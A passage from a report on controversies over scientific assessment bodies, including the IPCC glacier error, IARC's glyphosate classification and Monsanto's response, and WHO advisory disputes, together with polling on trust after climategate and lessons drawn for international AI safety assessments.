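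Governments were entitled to choose a new chair, so there was no obvious breach of the rules to investigate. The rules were weak because they let governments unseat a chair without giving a scientific reason. Eight years later, the IPCC still had not set formal qualifications for the post. If the aim was to make the panel less prominent, it failed, because the IPCC shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 2007 under Pachauri.

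### The emails and the glacier error

In 2009 someone released, without permission, emails that climate scientists at the University of East Anglia in England had exchanged with colleagues elsewhere. Many of the correspondents had contributed to IPCC reports, and critics claimed that the messages showed attempts to misrepresent climate data. Soon afterwards, news broke that the panel's fourth assessment, from 2007, contained a glaring mistake about glaciers. Polls in Britain and the United States then found that confidence in climate science had fallen.

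Many scientists responded that neither the emails nor the mistake undermined the main findings on human influence. The Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency checked the fourth assessment's section on the impacts of climate change and concluded that the key findings stood. It also noted that the summary for policymakers emphasized harmful effects more than the full text did, an approach that governments had agreed to. A check of published conclusions cannot settle whether the people in the emails behaved honestly.

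The glacier claim was wrong. The chapter on Asia gave a very high likelihood that Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035, "and perhaps sooner", if the Earth kept warming at its current rate. The next sentence contradicted this by stating that their area would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by the same year. The claim came from a report by the conservation group WWF that had not been peer reviewed. IPCC rules permitted such sources but required authors to assess their quality first and flag them in the list of references.

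The InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010), the outside review, traced how the claim survived. Six experts read the section in the first draft, and none criticised it. The second draft drew 12 expert comments, two of which should have stopped the error:

- David Saltz of Ben Gurion University noticed the contradiction: "100,000? You just said it will disappear." The authors left the text alone and later noted that they had "missed to clarify this one".
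- Hayley Fowler of Newcastle University doubted that the claim held for the very large glaciers of the Karakoram range, where measurements suggested expansion, and named papers to consult. The authors answered that they could not get hold of the references and would consider them in the final version.

A member of the IPCC's technical staff complained twice that the section had too few references, and the authors replied that they had added more. The Indian government, commenting on the draft summary, called the conclusion "very drastic" and wanted it supported or deleted. The authors cut and reworded that part of the summary but left the false claim in the chapter.

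Review Editors were supposed to make authors take comments like Fowler's seriously, but in this case they did not. The 1999 reform had put the right people in place without ensuring that they used their authority. Workload probably contributed, since reviewers sent more than 1,500 comments on the Asia chapter and about 90,000 on the whole fourth assessment.

The IPCC handled the discovery badly. It issued an official statement more than a month after the mistake became widely known, and even then did not say whether there had been an error or whether it would publish a correction. Its leaders explained that the top communications post was vacant and that the panel had lost contact with the teams behind the 2007 report, which had disbanded. The panel's full membership met only once a year, and nobody had clear authority to act between meetings.

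An early admission would have limited critics to complaining about one faulty paragraph on glaciers. By avoiding the question, the IPCC gave them a second, more general complaint, that it would not admit its mistakes. The InterAcademy Council concluded that poor communication had unnecessarily put the panel's reputation at risk and had contributed to the decline in public trust. The claim about reputation is well supported, but the council offered no measurement to support the claim about public trust. The IPCC answered later claims of error more quickly, either admitting a mistake or explaining why it thought a news report was wrong.

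### The InterAcademy Council review

United Nations Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon and Pachauri asked for the review in March 2010. The InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, appointed 12 experts under Harold Shapiro, an economist and former president of Princeton University. They had about four months to examine how the IPCC prepared its reports, corrected errors, managed itself and dealt with the media. They did not assess climate science, and their mandate did not include the conduct of the scientists in the emails.

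The review was less independent than it could have been. Pachauri was one of the people who requested it, and the main contract, worth $950,000, came from the UN Environment Programme, one of the IPCC's two parent organisations. But the academies chose the reviewers, 12 outside experts checked the draft, and more than 400 people gave evidence, including known critics. One critic, the atmospheric scientist John Christy, told the committee that authors did not always cite views they disagreed with. The reviewers took up his complaint and recommended that authors document the range of views they had considered.

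The reviewers found the process successful overall and its basic structure sound, but thought the IPCC had outgrown its management. Between the first and fourth assessments, the number of authors had tripled and the reports had become four times as long, while the governing structure had barely changed. Their most important criticisms covered five areas.

Review Editors did not use their full authority. The committee wanted them to pick out the most significant comments, so that authors could answer those in detail and spend less time on the rest. It also noted that the leaders responsible for each report chose its Review Editors, so the review was not truly independent.

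**Sources.** In the third assessment, peer-reviewed journal articles made up 84% of the references on physical science, 59% of those on impacts and 36% of those on ways to limit climate change. The committee did not want to ban other sources, which include useful data from governments and industry. But the rules required authors to flag such sources, and the committee found few places in the fourth assessment where they had done so.

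**Uncertainty.** Some authors had attached "high confidence" to statements with little evidence behind them, or to statements so vague that nobody could refute them.

The committee proposed a full-time executive director and an executive committee with three independent members, so that somebody could act between annual meetings. It also proposed limiting the chair to one assessment, because it considered up to 12 years in office too long in such a contested field.

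The IPCC had no conflict-of-interest policy for its chair or authors. Critics had questioned Pachauri's roles as an adviser to energy companies and a member of their boards. The committee did not investigate these criticisms, but it recommended a strict policy for everyone who prepared the reports. It suggested treating strong opinions separately from conflicts of interest, because an author team can balance differing opinions but should normally avoid conflicts of interest.

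The reviewers heard more complaints about line-by-line approval than about any other step. Meetings ran for days and often ended with all-night sessions, which favoured large delegations and people with stamina. The committee still kept the procedure because it gives governments a stake in the conclusions. It asked only that governments send written comments beforehand.

Edwards writes that the IPCC has adopted the changes the review recommended. This is at least partly true, since the IPCC's *Procedures for the Preparation, Review, Acceptance, Adoption, Approval and Publication* of its reports include an annex on the use of literature and a protocol for dealing with possible errors. But his account of working as an author on the sixth assessment fits less well with a complete overhaul. Authors still had to respond to every comment, although the committee had wanted them to skip the purely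 editorial ones, and the total number of comments had risen to almost 200,000. Of the three Review Editors on his chapter, one was exceptionally diligent and the other two less so.

The wider review brought in useful critics. Almost anyone who claims relevant expertise may now comment, and Edwards found that people with no scientific affiliation and no publications beyond blog posts occasionally caught significant errors. Objections to the way a whole subject is framed are less likely to succeed. When the IPCC prepared a special report on 1.5°C of warming in 2018, many reviewers were uneasy that it treated burning plant matter and burying the carbon dioxide as workable on a vast scale. Authors deflected some of this criticism by saying that the IPCC must not prescribe policy. The report kept the framing, which Edwards considers misleading.

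### Whether the attacks or the reforms made a difference

None of these episodes shows what would have happened without the attack. Seitz's article did not stop the US government from using the second assessment. Five weeks after the article appeared, an American official quoted the assessment at length in Geneva and announced support for binding targets. The article may have had no effect on the decision, or the administration might have gone further without it. Edwards and Schneider did not think anyone could know how much the assessment itself had contributed.

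The emails, the glacier error and the IPCC's poor reply came so close together in 2009 and 2010 that no one can tell from a later drop in public confidence how much each contributed, or whether something else caused it. Case histories also overrepresent attacks that drew attention. An accusation that journalists ignored in 1996 would leave little trace, so the famous disputes may make attacks look more powerful than they usually are.

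The climate panel had Review Editors for both its third assessment, in 2001, and its fourth, in 2007, but the two were received quite differently. The InterAcademy Council's chair recalled that concerns after the third were similar to those after the fourth but more muted. The fourth contained an embarrassing mistake and faced a more hostile public debate. Having Review Editors may have helped both times, but it was clearly not enough to determine how people responded.

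The documents can establish whether each charge was accurate. The critics of the glacier claim had found a real error and a real failure of review. Seitz had found a gap in the rules and wrongly presented it as fraud. The campaign against Watson exposed no fault in any IPCC report and involved the least criticism of the science, but it was the only one of these attacks that removed someone from office. The accuracy of the charges therefore did not determine which attacks succeeded.

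### How far the climate cases apply to AI

The UN AI Panel could easily face a dispute like the climate panel's over chapter 8, because its annual deadline makes late changes likely. Its leaders could, with little effort, adopt a rule stating when a text becomes final and who may change it afterwards. The International AI Safety Report is less exposed because critics have no government-approved version to compare with the published one. Someone with an earlier draft could still point to a caution missing from the published report.

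The glacier error is probably the closest parallel. Like the WWF report, a company's account of its own safety tests may be right, but an independent reviewer may not have checked it. Velasco and colleagues recommend that scientific panels draw on knowledge from the private sector while avoiding conflicts of interest. To do this, the panel would need people with the time and authority to question such sources. It could use its thematic briefs to correct a mistake more quickly than the IPCC could in 2010.

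Leaders of the UN's AI panel may be vulnerable in the way Robert Watson was as chair of the climate panel, because a government that disliked one of them could lobby the General Assembly against another term.

The biggest difference between climate and AI assessments is how much evidence remains after a mistake. When the glacier claim was discredited, the IPCC's defenders could point to a large body of physical science that did not depend on it. Defenders of an AI assessment could do the same for well-documented harms, such as those from AI-generated media, but a single discredited study might weaken the case for loss-of-control risks much more.

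## Case histories: cancer, pandemics, agriculture and biodiversity

IARC's critics attacked the main conclusion of an assessment, rather than one claim in a long report as with the glacier error. In March 2015 IARC classified glyphosate, the world's most widely used weedkiller, as probably carcinogenic. Regulators in Europe and the United States also reviewed it and disagreed with IARC. Monsanto, which made Roundup from glyphosate, had begun planning its response before IARC's experts met. Cancer patients later sued the company, and the lawsuits made many of its internal documents public.

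### What IARC found

A working group of 17 experts from 11 countries met in Lyon from 3 to 10 March to evaluate glyphosate and four other pesticides. They classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans" (Group 2A) because they found "limited" evidence of cancer in people and "sufficient" evidence in laboratory animals (IARC, 2015).

"Limited" has a fixed meaning here, which *Glyphosate toxicity and carcinogenicity* (Tarazona, Court-Marques and colleagues, 2017) explains: studies have found a link between exposure and cancer, and a causal explanation is credible, but researchers cannot confidently rule out chance, bias or some other influence. The link in this case was with non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system. It appeared in some studies that compared patients with healthy people, but not in studies that followed people over time.

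IARC assesses hazard, meaning whether something can cause cancer under some circumstances. It leaves other bodies to assess risk, which is how much cancer to expect from a particular exposure. Its groups therefore reflect the strength of the evidence, not the size of the danger. Tobacco, plutonium and processed meat are all in Group 1 because the evidence that each causes cancer is strong, although they cause very different numbers of cancers. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) pointed out in a letter that glyphosate shares Group 2A with red meat and frying food at high temperatures, according to FoodNavigator's *EFSA defends its stance on glyphosate as the war of words continues* (2016).

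In 2016 a joint panel of WHO and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization concluded that glyphosate in food was unlikely to give people cancer. This seemed to contradict the conclusion of IARC, which is itself part of WHO. But both conclusions could be correct, because IARC had assessed hazard and the joint panel had estimated the risk from diet. The panel could not rule out that very high doses caused cancer in mice.

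### Why regulators disagreed

EFSA and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) disagreed with IARC about the hazard too. In a 2017 draft, the EPA called glyphosate "not likely to be carcinogenic to humans". Tarazona and colleagues, who work for EFSA and Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment, give specific reasons for the European decision, though they took part in the assessment themselves.

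One difference was that European assessors had more data than IARC, whose working groups use only publicly available studies. For animal studies of glyphosate, the working group relied mainly on regulators' summaries of company studies, published in 1993 and 2004. European assessors read the original reports, along with five further company studies that they judged valid. The EPA likewise said it had considered "a significantly more extensive and relevant dataset", as quoted in KBIA's *Supreme Court overturns $1.25 million Roundup lawsuit* (2026).

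IARC also treats a pesticide and the products that contain it as one agent, because farmers are exposed to the whole mixture. European regulators assess the active ingredient separately from the rest of the formula. The two sides also weighed the human studies differently. Most of the European experts considered the evidence from these studies very limited and gave more weight to the research that had followed people over time and found no link.

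More data helps only if the data is good. *Novel strategies and new tools to curtail the health effects of pesticides*, a commentary on pesticide regulation, criticises regulators for relying mostly on company tests when they assessed whether glyphosate damages genes. Only about 1% of those tests gave a positive result. Readers cannot tell from that percentage alone whether glyphosate is harmless to genes or the companies ran tests that were unlikely to detect the harm.

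Regulators in Canada, Australia and Japan agree with the EPA, according to Hjelmaas (2026) in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*. Their agreement is a good reason to doubt IARC's finding, though a weaker one than the number of countries suggests if they all relied on the same company studies. A reader applying Anderson's test would have found no consensus to accept, so people could reject the classification on scientific grounds without accusing anyone of misconduct.

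### The charges against IARC's procedure

On 23 March 2015, Monsanto's chief technology officer, Robb Fraley, accused IARC of "cherry picking" data, as Scientific American's *Widely Used Herbicide Linked to Cancer* reported. IARC had left out studies that regulators used, but it did so under a written rule that applied to every substance. The rule admits company research that is public and detailed enough to check. In a briefing for its governing bodies, IARC (2018) defended the rule, saying it lets others examine the basis of its decisions without having to trust the agency.

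In 2017 Reuters compared a draft of the glyphosate assessment with the published version and reported that IARC had edited out findings that the chemical did not cause cancer. The charge closely resembled the one against Santer over chapter 8. IARC (2017) rejected the charge and later explained that most of the changes concerned a single review article co-written by a Monsanto scientist, which the working group thought gave too little information for an independent evaluation. The group's members, not IARC staff, write the drafts before they meet and revise them together over eight days.

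This explanation is plausible, but readers of the glyphosate assessment cannot check it. To protect its experts from pressure, IARC keeps its drafts confidential and does not record which expert asked for which change. The IPCC, by contrast, had kept the reviewers' objections and the authors' replies, so the InterAcademy Council could trace the glacier error comment by comment.

IARC admits observers, who see every draft, and one attended the meeting for Monsanto. He later said that the meeting had followed IARC's procedures. The French newspaper Le Monde found an email in which he offered to help the company draft statements but asked it to keep his name out of its public relations material. Because he was willing to help Monsanto, his account is good evidence that IARC followed its rules, though it doesn't show whether the rules were wise.

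The rule on public data, designed to make the evidence checkable, kept out relevant results from the Agricultural Health Study, which has followed American pesticide users since the 1990s. Aaron Blair, one of IARC's experts, led the study and had helped to produce those results. Reuters reported in June 2017 that the working group had not considered the newer, unpublished results. The group had read the study's earlier papers, which found no link between glyphosate and non-Hodgkin lymphoma, and had decided that other studies outweighed them. The newer analysis came out 30 months after the meeting and again found no such link. Blair testified that nothing Monsanto's lawyers had shown him changed his opinion.

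IARC was at least quick to reply to its critics. When Reuters published an article on 28 February 2018 about IARC's review of benzene, the agency replied the next day. The IPCC had taken more than a month to respond to criticism about the glaciers.

### Christopher Portier's ties

Critics also attacked Christopher Portier, an American scientist who advised the working group. He worked part-time for the Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, and IARC disclosed this tie two months before the meeting. Because of the tie, he attended as an "Invited Specialist". IARC told Congress that he could read the drafts and speak, but could not write about the cancer data or take part in the evaluation.

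Later in March a law firm preparing to sue Monsanto hired him as a consultant. Corporate Europe Observatory (2017), which campaigns against corporate lobbying, says the firm first approached him about glyphosate around 26 March, more than two weeks after the meeting. By May 2017 two law firms had paid him about $150,000, according to a deposition that Fox News described.

Lamar Smith, the Texas Republican who chaired the House Science Committee, alleged that Portier had already been working with one of the firms for months when he joined the IARC meeting. Domel reported for the Texas Farm Bureau that Smith based this on Portier's deposition. Portier told Corporate Europe Observatory that he had misspoken and had never had a contract with a law firm before that March. Monsanto's lawyers questioned him about it in court in 2018, and Wisner Baum (2018), a law firm for the plaintiffs, published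 the transcript. Portier said he had not considered his earlier conversations with the firm a conflict, but agreed that his glyphosate contract would have been one if he had signed or even discussed it before the meeting.

He had also told a farming magazine that "nobody has paid me a cent to do what I'm doing with glyphosate". Courthouse News reported that Monsanto's lawyer compared this remark with the contract, which Portier had signed nine days after the classification. Portier told Fox News that he had fully disclosed the work in his letters to regulators.

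The contract gives readers good reason to discount what Portier said about glyphosate afterwards, but hardly any reason to discount the classification, because he had no vote and none of the participants, including Monsanto's observer, reported that he had tried to exert undue influence. IARC's director wrote in a letter to Congress that the agency could not be responsible for what Portier did after the meeting (IARC, 2018). IARC indeed had no authority over him by then, but few newspaper readers will distinguish what an adviser did at a meeting in March from what he did in April.

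### What Monsanto's documents showed

Monsanto wrote its *Preparedness and Engagement Plan for IARC Carcinogen Rating of Glyphosate* (2015) in February, before the experts met. One item, "Orchestrate Outcry with IARC Decision", is dated 10 March, the last day of the meeting, and calls for media work on both "process and outcome". The company also wanted to "provide cover" for regulators so they could keep approving glyphosate. In another February draft, *Glyphosate Key Points Following IARC Decision* (2015), Monsanto proposed that trade associations and "credible third parties" lead the response while it played a secondary role. It was preparing for a Group 2B rating, "possibly carcinogenic", which was milder than the one IARC gave.

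Monsanto had therefore decided to criticise the procedure before it could know of anything wrong with it, so the outcry is poor evidence that something went wrong in Lyon. The later charges may still be true, and each has to be checked.

Democratic staff of the House Science Committee collected many of Monsanto's emails in a report, *Spinning Science & Silencing Scientists* (2018). The report is partisan, but it quotes the emails at length, and the public broadcaster KQED reported some of the same ones. In February 2015 a Monsanto scientist, William Heydens, suggested that staff "ghost-write" sections of a paper which outside experts "would just edit & sign". In March a scientific journal published a review that found no cause for concern about cancer. Its lead author was Helmut Greim, an outside toxicologist. Another named author, Monsanto employee David Saltmiras, later wrote in a summary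 of his work that he "ghost wrote" the review. Some of the outside scientists mentioned in the emails have denied taking part in any such arrangement.

Tarazona and colleagues mention the same review because it made raw data from company studies public. Monsanto's paper made the evidence easier to check, but much of its authorship was hidden.

Monsanto also drafted an article for Forbes. Henry Miller, a fellow at the Hoover Institution, a conservative think tank, had agreed to write against IARC and asked the company for a "high quality draft". Forbes published the draft largely unchanged in March 2015, then removed all of Miller's articles when it learned of Monsanto's role.

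Monsanto then convened its own expert panel to produce a rival assessment. Heydens told John Acquavella, a retired employee working on the panel as a consultant, that management did not want former staff named as authors. Acquavella replied, "We call that ghost writing and it is unethical." Heydens called the matter a misunderstanding, and the company eventually listed Acquavella as an author.

All of this relied on readers judging a claim by who seemed to be making it. A toxicologist's name on a paper or a columnist's name on an article helped Monsanto because the public would have discounted the same words from the company. Goldman's cues fail here, since even a novice who carefully checks an author's employer is misled.

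Some of the pressure fell on individual scientists. Monsanto's law firm wrote to all the non-American members of the working group, and IARC reminded the parties not to intimidate its experts. In 2016 CropLife America, the pesticide trade association, complained to the EPA that the epidemiologist Peter Infante was biased against industry. The EPA dropped him from its advisory panel on glyphosate without giving a reason.

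### Pressure from Congress

Monsanto had called the classification "junk science" and asked WHO to retract it, according to IARC (2016). WHO did not, but members of the US Congress took up the complaint. In October 2016 the House Oversight Committee summoned the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to explain why American taxpayers supported IARC, according to *U.S. House Committee Wages War on Finding* (Beyond Pesticides, 2016). The NIH had funded IARC's evaluations for more than 30 years, and the inquiry obviously threatened that funding.

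The House Science Committee then sent letters to IARC's director and held a hearing on 6 February 2018. The Republican majority's hearing notice, *In Defense of Scientific Integrity* (2018), listed four witnesses, none representing IARC: an EPA adviser, the head of a science communication company, a retired government statistician and a scientist from the Natural Resources Defense Council. Agri-Pulse reported that a committee spokesman could not say afterwards what would come of the hearing.

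*IARC Monographs Program and public health under siege by corporate interests* (2018), which Infante co-wrote, describes these interventions as part of a campaign by companies with money at stake. Monsanto's plan supports that description of the company, but it does not show that every member of Congress who asked questions was acting for Monsanto. A legislature is also entitled to question what it funds.

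### What courts and regulators did with the finding

The finding on glyphosate led both the European Union and the joint WHO panel to reconsider the evidence, and both then reached more reassuring conclusions. California's environmental agency decided to label glyphosate as a carcinogen.

The classification had its largest effect in American courts, where more than 100,000 people brought claims. Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, removed glyphosate from the consumer version of Roundup because of the litigation. In February 2026 it proposed a $7.25 billion settlement, according to The Spokesman-Review's *US Supreme Court scales back Roundup cancer suits in win for Bayer*.

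One plaintiff, John Durnell of Missouri, developed non-Hodgkin lymphoma after about 20 years of using Roundup. A jury awarded him $1.25 million because the label carried no cancer warning. On 25 June 2026 the Supreme Court overturned the award by seven votes to two. As Hjelmaas explains, federal law prevents states from requiring anything on a pesticide label that differs from what the EPA has approved, and the EPA had approved the label without a warning. The court did not decide whether glyphosate causes cancer.

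Most regulators rejected IARC's classification, while thousands of patients and their lawyers based lawsuits on it. IARC did not withdraw the classification despite the attacks. They may have made regulators more comfortable disagreeing, but regulators also had their own scientific reasons, and nobody can separate the two influences.

### The influenza advisers of 2009

WHO declared an influenza pandemic in June 2009 on the advice of an emergency committee whose membership it kept secret to shield the experts from outside pressure. Governments bought large stocks of vaccines and antiviral drugs, but the disease proved milder than many had feared. In June 2010 the BMJ and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that drug companies had paid some of the scientists behind WHO's earlier pandemic guidance. The reports led people to ask who sat on the secret committee. WHO published the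 names that August, when it declared the pandemic over.

In 2011, a review committee led by Harvey Fineberg, then president of the US Institute of Medicine, found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced WHO's decisions, but it criticised WHO for disclosing its advisers' ties so late. Five members of the emergency committee and one adviser had declared possible conflicts of interest to WHO, which judged none serious enough to exclude anyone. The secrecy probably did more harm than the ties themselves. By refusing to name the people involved, WHO left itself unable to defend their declared interests or answer suspicions about them.

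### The study of COVID-19's origins

In early 2021, international scientists convened by WHO spent four weeks in China investigating the origin of the COVID-19 virus with Chinese colleagues. Their joint report called a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely". On the day it came out, WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that the team had struggled to obtain raw data and that the laboratory hypothesis needed more investigation. The United States and 13 other governments complained about the lack of access to complete data.

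Peter Daszak, a member of the international team, ran EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit that had passed US research money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology, the laboratory most often named in theories of an accident. The link was public knowledge before the trip, but Daszak had not always declared it. In February 2020 he had helped organise a letter in the Lancet that condemned theories of an unnatural origin, and its signatories declared no competing interests. The journal published a fuller disclosure from him in June 2021.

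The charge against Daszak was stronger than the one against Portier because Daszak's tie existed before the study began, he was a full member of the team, and the finding suited his organisation. Replacing him would not have solved the larger problem, which was that China controlled the records that could have confirmed or refuted the conclusion. In June 2025, a later WHO advisory group reported that China had still not supplied information the group had requested.

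### Industry's place in agriculture and pollination

The International Assessment of Agricultural Knowledge, Science and Technology for Development (2008) had about 400 authors. Its director was Robert Watson, whom governments had voted out as chair of the IPCC in 2002. Companies and campaign groups took part alongside governments. The agrochemical companies Syngenta and BASF left before the end, unhappy with how the drafts treated genetically modified crops. Nearly 60 governments approved the result, but the United States, Canada and Australia did not fully approve its summary. The dispute was about the conclusions, not undisclosed conflicts of interest, and the companies' departure made it easier to call those conclusions one-sided.

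The UN-backed biodiversity panel, IPBES, drew the opposite complaint, that it had included industry scientists. Its assessment of bees and other pollinators had authors employed by Bayer and Syngenta, which sold insecticides suspected of harming bees. Axel Hochkirch, Philip McGowan and Jeroen van der Sluijs objected in Nature in 2014 and called for rules on who could be an author. The scientists' employers were already public, so critics argued about whether such people should write the text at all. The summary that governments approved in 2016 reported evidence that the insecticides harm bees, so it is unlikely that the company scientists controlled the outcome, though they may have influenced the wording.

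### Disclosure, checkable evidence and powerful opponents

| Case | Was the tie disclosed beforehand? | Could outsiders check the evidence? | Did a powerful actor stand to lose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glyphosate | Advocacy job, yes; the law-firm work came later | Studies, yes; drafts, no | Yes, Monsanto |
| Influenza advisers | To WHO, but not to the public | Partly; the committee met in private | No obvious one; drug companies gained |
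| COVID-19 origins | Publicly known, but missing from the 2020 letter | No, China held the raw data | Yes, China and the Wuhan laboratory |
| Agriculture | Yes | Mostly | Yes, agrochemical companies |
| Pollination | Yes | Mostly | Yes, insecticide makers |

Disclosure changed what these disputes were about, though it did not prevent any of them. The biodiversity panel had to defend a choice it had made in public, while WHO had to defend having hidden ties in 2009, even though they turned out to be minor.

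Evidence that outsiders can check seems to matter most once critics attack an assessment. Scientists can still use published studies to debate glyphosate, whatever they think of Portier. But readers of the COVID-19 study had to take the team's word, so doubts about one member spread to the whole report.

A powerful opponent seems to make an attack longer and better organised. Monsanto, for example, could pay for papers, lawyers and trade associations. But controversy can also arise without such an opponent, as it did when journalists pursued the influenza advisers and when independent scientists objected to the pollination authors.

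The UN AI Panel and the International AI Safety Report face several of the problems seen in the glyphosate case. If assessors refuse to use AI companies' unpublished safety tests, they will miss important evidence, but if they use them, they will be asking readers to trust results that nobody outside the companies can check. A finding that an AI system can do something dangerous in a test describes a hazard, but headlines may present it as a forecast. AI experts may also take paid work with a developer or a law firm soon after signing a report, as Portier did. But AI companies do not all want the same conclusion, so they are less likely than the pesticide industry to join in attacking an assessment.

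Like the climate disputes, these five cases are included only because they became controversies, so they cannot show how often a tie leads to controversy. As a limited comparison, the same IARC experts evaluated four other pesticides that week under the same rules, and none of those evaluations became nearly as famous as the one on glyphosate, the weedkiller in Monsanto's best-known product.

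## What surveys show about trust and about scandals

Case histories can show whether an accusation was true, but researchers need surveys to find out how many people heard it and what they thought of it. One team surveyed Americans about climate change a year before the climate emails came out in 2009, in the affair that critics named "climategate", and repeated many of its questions a few weeks afterwards.

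### Polls before and after the climate emails

Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues (2012), in *Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust*, compared the two surveys. The first had 2,164 respondents and ran from 7 October to 12 November 2008. The second had 1,001 and ran from 24 December 2009 to early January 2010. Both used the same online panel, which the polling company had recruited by dialling random telephone numbers, so the samples should represent American adults fairly well.

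Belief, worry and trust all fell between the two surveys. The last column comes from a later poll, in May 2011.

| Share of American adults who | Autumn 2008 | New Year 2010 | May 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| think global warming is happening | 71% | 57% | 64% |
| think people are the main cause | 57% | 47% | 47% |
| are somewhat or very worried | 63% | 50% | 52% |
| trust scientists as a source on global warming | 83% | 74% | 76% |

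Even at the lowest point, Americans trusted scientists on this subject far more than television weather reporters (56%), President Obama (51%) or the mainstream news media (36%).

Only 29% of the adults surveyed said they had heard anything in the news about "controversial emails between climate scientists in England and the US", while 56% said they had not and the rest did not know. Some of the 29% had not followed the story at all, so only about a quarter of adults had followed it even a little.

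The researchers asked this quarter of respondents whether the stories had increased or reduced their trust in climate scientists. Of these, 53% reported less trust, 43% no change and 5% more. Those who reported less trust made up 12% or 13% of all adults.

Among people who had followed the story, 80% of conservatives said they trusted climate scientists less, compared with 9% of liberals. Ideology and party together accounted for 37% of the variation in reported loss of trust, while age, sex, education, income and race accounted for about 1%. A strongly individualistic outlook, which usually goes with opposition to government action on climate, predicted the loss better than conservatism did. Leiserowitz and colleagues compare the emails to a Rorschach inkblot test, in which people see what they already have in mind.

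The figures for followers come from fewer than 300 people and depend on respondents' own accounts of why they changed their minds. Someone who had distrusted climate scientists for years might well tick "much less trust" just to express disapproval. The 80% figure therefore probably overstates the share of conservatives who changed their minds, though the gap between conservatives and liberals is too wide to be explained by sampling error.

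### Why two polls cannot isolate a scandal

To measure the effect of the emails, a researcher would need to know what Americans would have thought in January 2010 if nobody had released them. The 2008 survey doesn't show this, because much else changed in the fourteen months between the surveys.

The economy is the most obvious rival explanation. American unemployment stood at 6.6% in October 2008 and later reached 10%, and people who fear for their jobs may worry less about the climate. Leiserowitz and colleagues cite a county-level study by Kahn and Kotchen, which found that high unemployment was associated with falling concern about the environment and falling support for climate policy. By 2009, the evening news on the three main American networks was also giving global warming about a fifth of the attention it had received in early 2007. The second survey also followed an unusually cold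 and snowy December.

Party leaders may have influenced opinion too. James Inhofe, a Republican senator, called for criminal investigations of 17 climate scientists, so conservatives who lost trust may have been responding to politicians as much as to the emails. In *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025) found that conservatives trusted scientists less in some countries, but found no clear link between ideology and trust in most. They suggest that political leaders' attitudes may explain such patterns better than voters' own ideology does. They did not test this on the events of 2009, but it fits the lopsided American reaction.

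The timing also suggests that the emails were not the only cause of the decline. Gallup had already recorded a significant fall in climate concern in the spring of 2009, months before the emails became public.

The emails probably explain only part of the fall in Americans' belief that warming was happening. The share who believed it fell by 14 percentage points, but only about 25% of Americans had followed the story. For the story to have caused the whole fall through those followers alone, more than half of them would have had to stop believing within weeks. Only 47% of followers said the stories had made them more certain that warming was not happening, and some of those had surely rejected it already. The emails could explain more of the 9-point fall in trust in scientists, since 12% or 13% of adults said the stories had made them trust scientists less, but only if most of those people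 had trusted scientists beforehand.

Comparing people who followed the story with those who didn't wouldn't solve the problem either, because people who already doubted the science had more reason to follow the story. Re-interviewing the same people would show whose views had changed, but not why. Researchers can avoid this problem only by running experiments that randomly assign who reads about a scandal.

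### How long the damage lasted

Public attention to the emails and to the IPCC's glacier error was brief. Anderegg and Goldsmith used Google Trends, which tracks how often people search for a term, and found short bursts of searching after heavy media coverage, according to Princeton University's *Public interest in climate change unshaken by scandal, but unstirred by science* (2014). They also found that a search term they took as a sign of scepticism was more common in the year before the events than in the year after. Goldsmith concluded that the level of scepticism had not changed in the long term.

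That goes further than the data allow. Carbon Brief's *What Google searches can and can't reveal about climate skepticism* points out that someone who searches for an alleged hoax may be looking for proof of wrongdoing or for a rebuttal. The two researchers acknowledged that search data give no insight into changes of opinion. The Christian Science Monitor's *Are Americans losing interest in global warming* adds that the method of inferring public interest from searches came from a British study and may not suit Americans.

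The polls moderately support the idea that the shock was temporary. By May 2011, belief in warming had regained half of what it had lost. But trust in scientists had risen only from 74% to 76%, which is within the margin of error, and the share of people who blamed human activity had not recovered at all. The weak economy outlasted the news stories, so nobody can tell whether the emails contributed to the slow recovery.

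A small group of people stayed interested in the affair. Lewandowsky (2014), in *Conspiratory fascination versus public interest*, answered Anderegg and Goldsmith by looking at blogs that dispute climate science. DeSmog, a website that campaigns against such blogs, quotes the finding in *Climate Deniers Still Tout Debunked Conspiracy 5 Years On* (2014) that their fascination with the affair was "continued and growing" while public interest faded. Committed critics can therefore revive an accusation that most people have forgotten when the next report appears.

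The affair may also have affected people who pass climate science on to others. Maibach, Witte and Wilson surveyed television weathercasters for *Climategate Undermined Belief in Global Warming Among Many American TV Meteorologists*. Those who had followed the story gave climate scientists an average trust score of 2.8, compared with 3.2 among those who had not, and gave the IPCC 2.2, compared with 2.7. Ideology predicted who reacted badly, but professional certification did not. The link between following the story and lower trust is only a correlation, since weathercasters who were already distrustful may have been keener to follow it.

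The same scores show that weathercasters, whether or not they had followed the story, trusted the IPCC about half a point less than they trusted the scientists whose research it reviews. Estimating trust in an assessment body from trust in scientists may therefore give too high a figure.

### Trust in scientists around the world

Cologna and colleagues tested the common claim that there is a worldwide crisis of trust in science. Between November 2022 and August 2023, 71,922 people in 68 countries answered their online questionnaire. These countries contain 79% of the world's population, and the researchers weighted the answers to match each country's mix of age, gender and education.

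Respondents rated scientists on twelve items covering competence, honesty, goodwill and openness to other people's views. On a scale from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high), the average was 3.62, and no country's average fell into the low range. Trust was relatively low in Russia, Kazakhstan and several other former Soviet republics and satellite states. The survey showed no clear pattern of lower trust in Africa and Latin America, which earlier studies had found.

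The average hides how much surer people were of scientists' ability than of their willingness to listen. 78% thought scientists were qualified to do important research, 57% thought most of them were honest, and only 42% thought they paid attention to others' views. Ability matters mainly for credibility, while openness and goodwill matter more for legitimacy. A panel therefore has less public trust to draw on when critics call it closed or self-interested than when they call its members incompetent.

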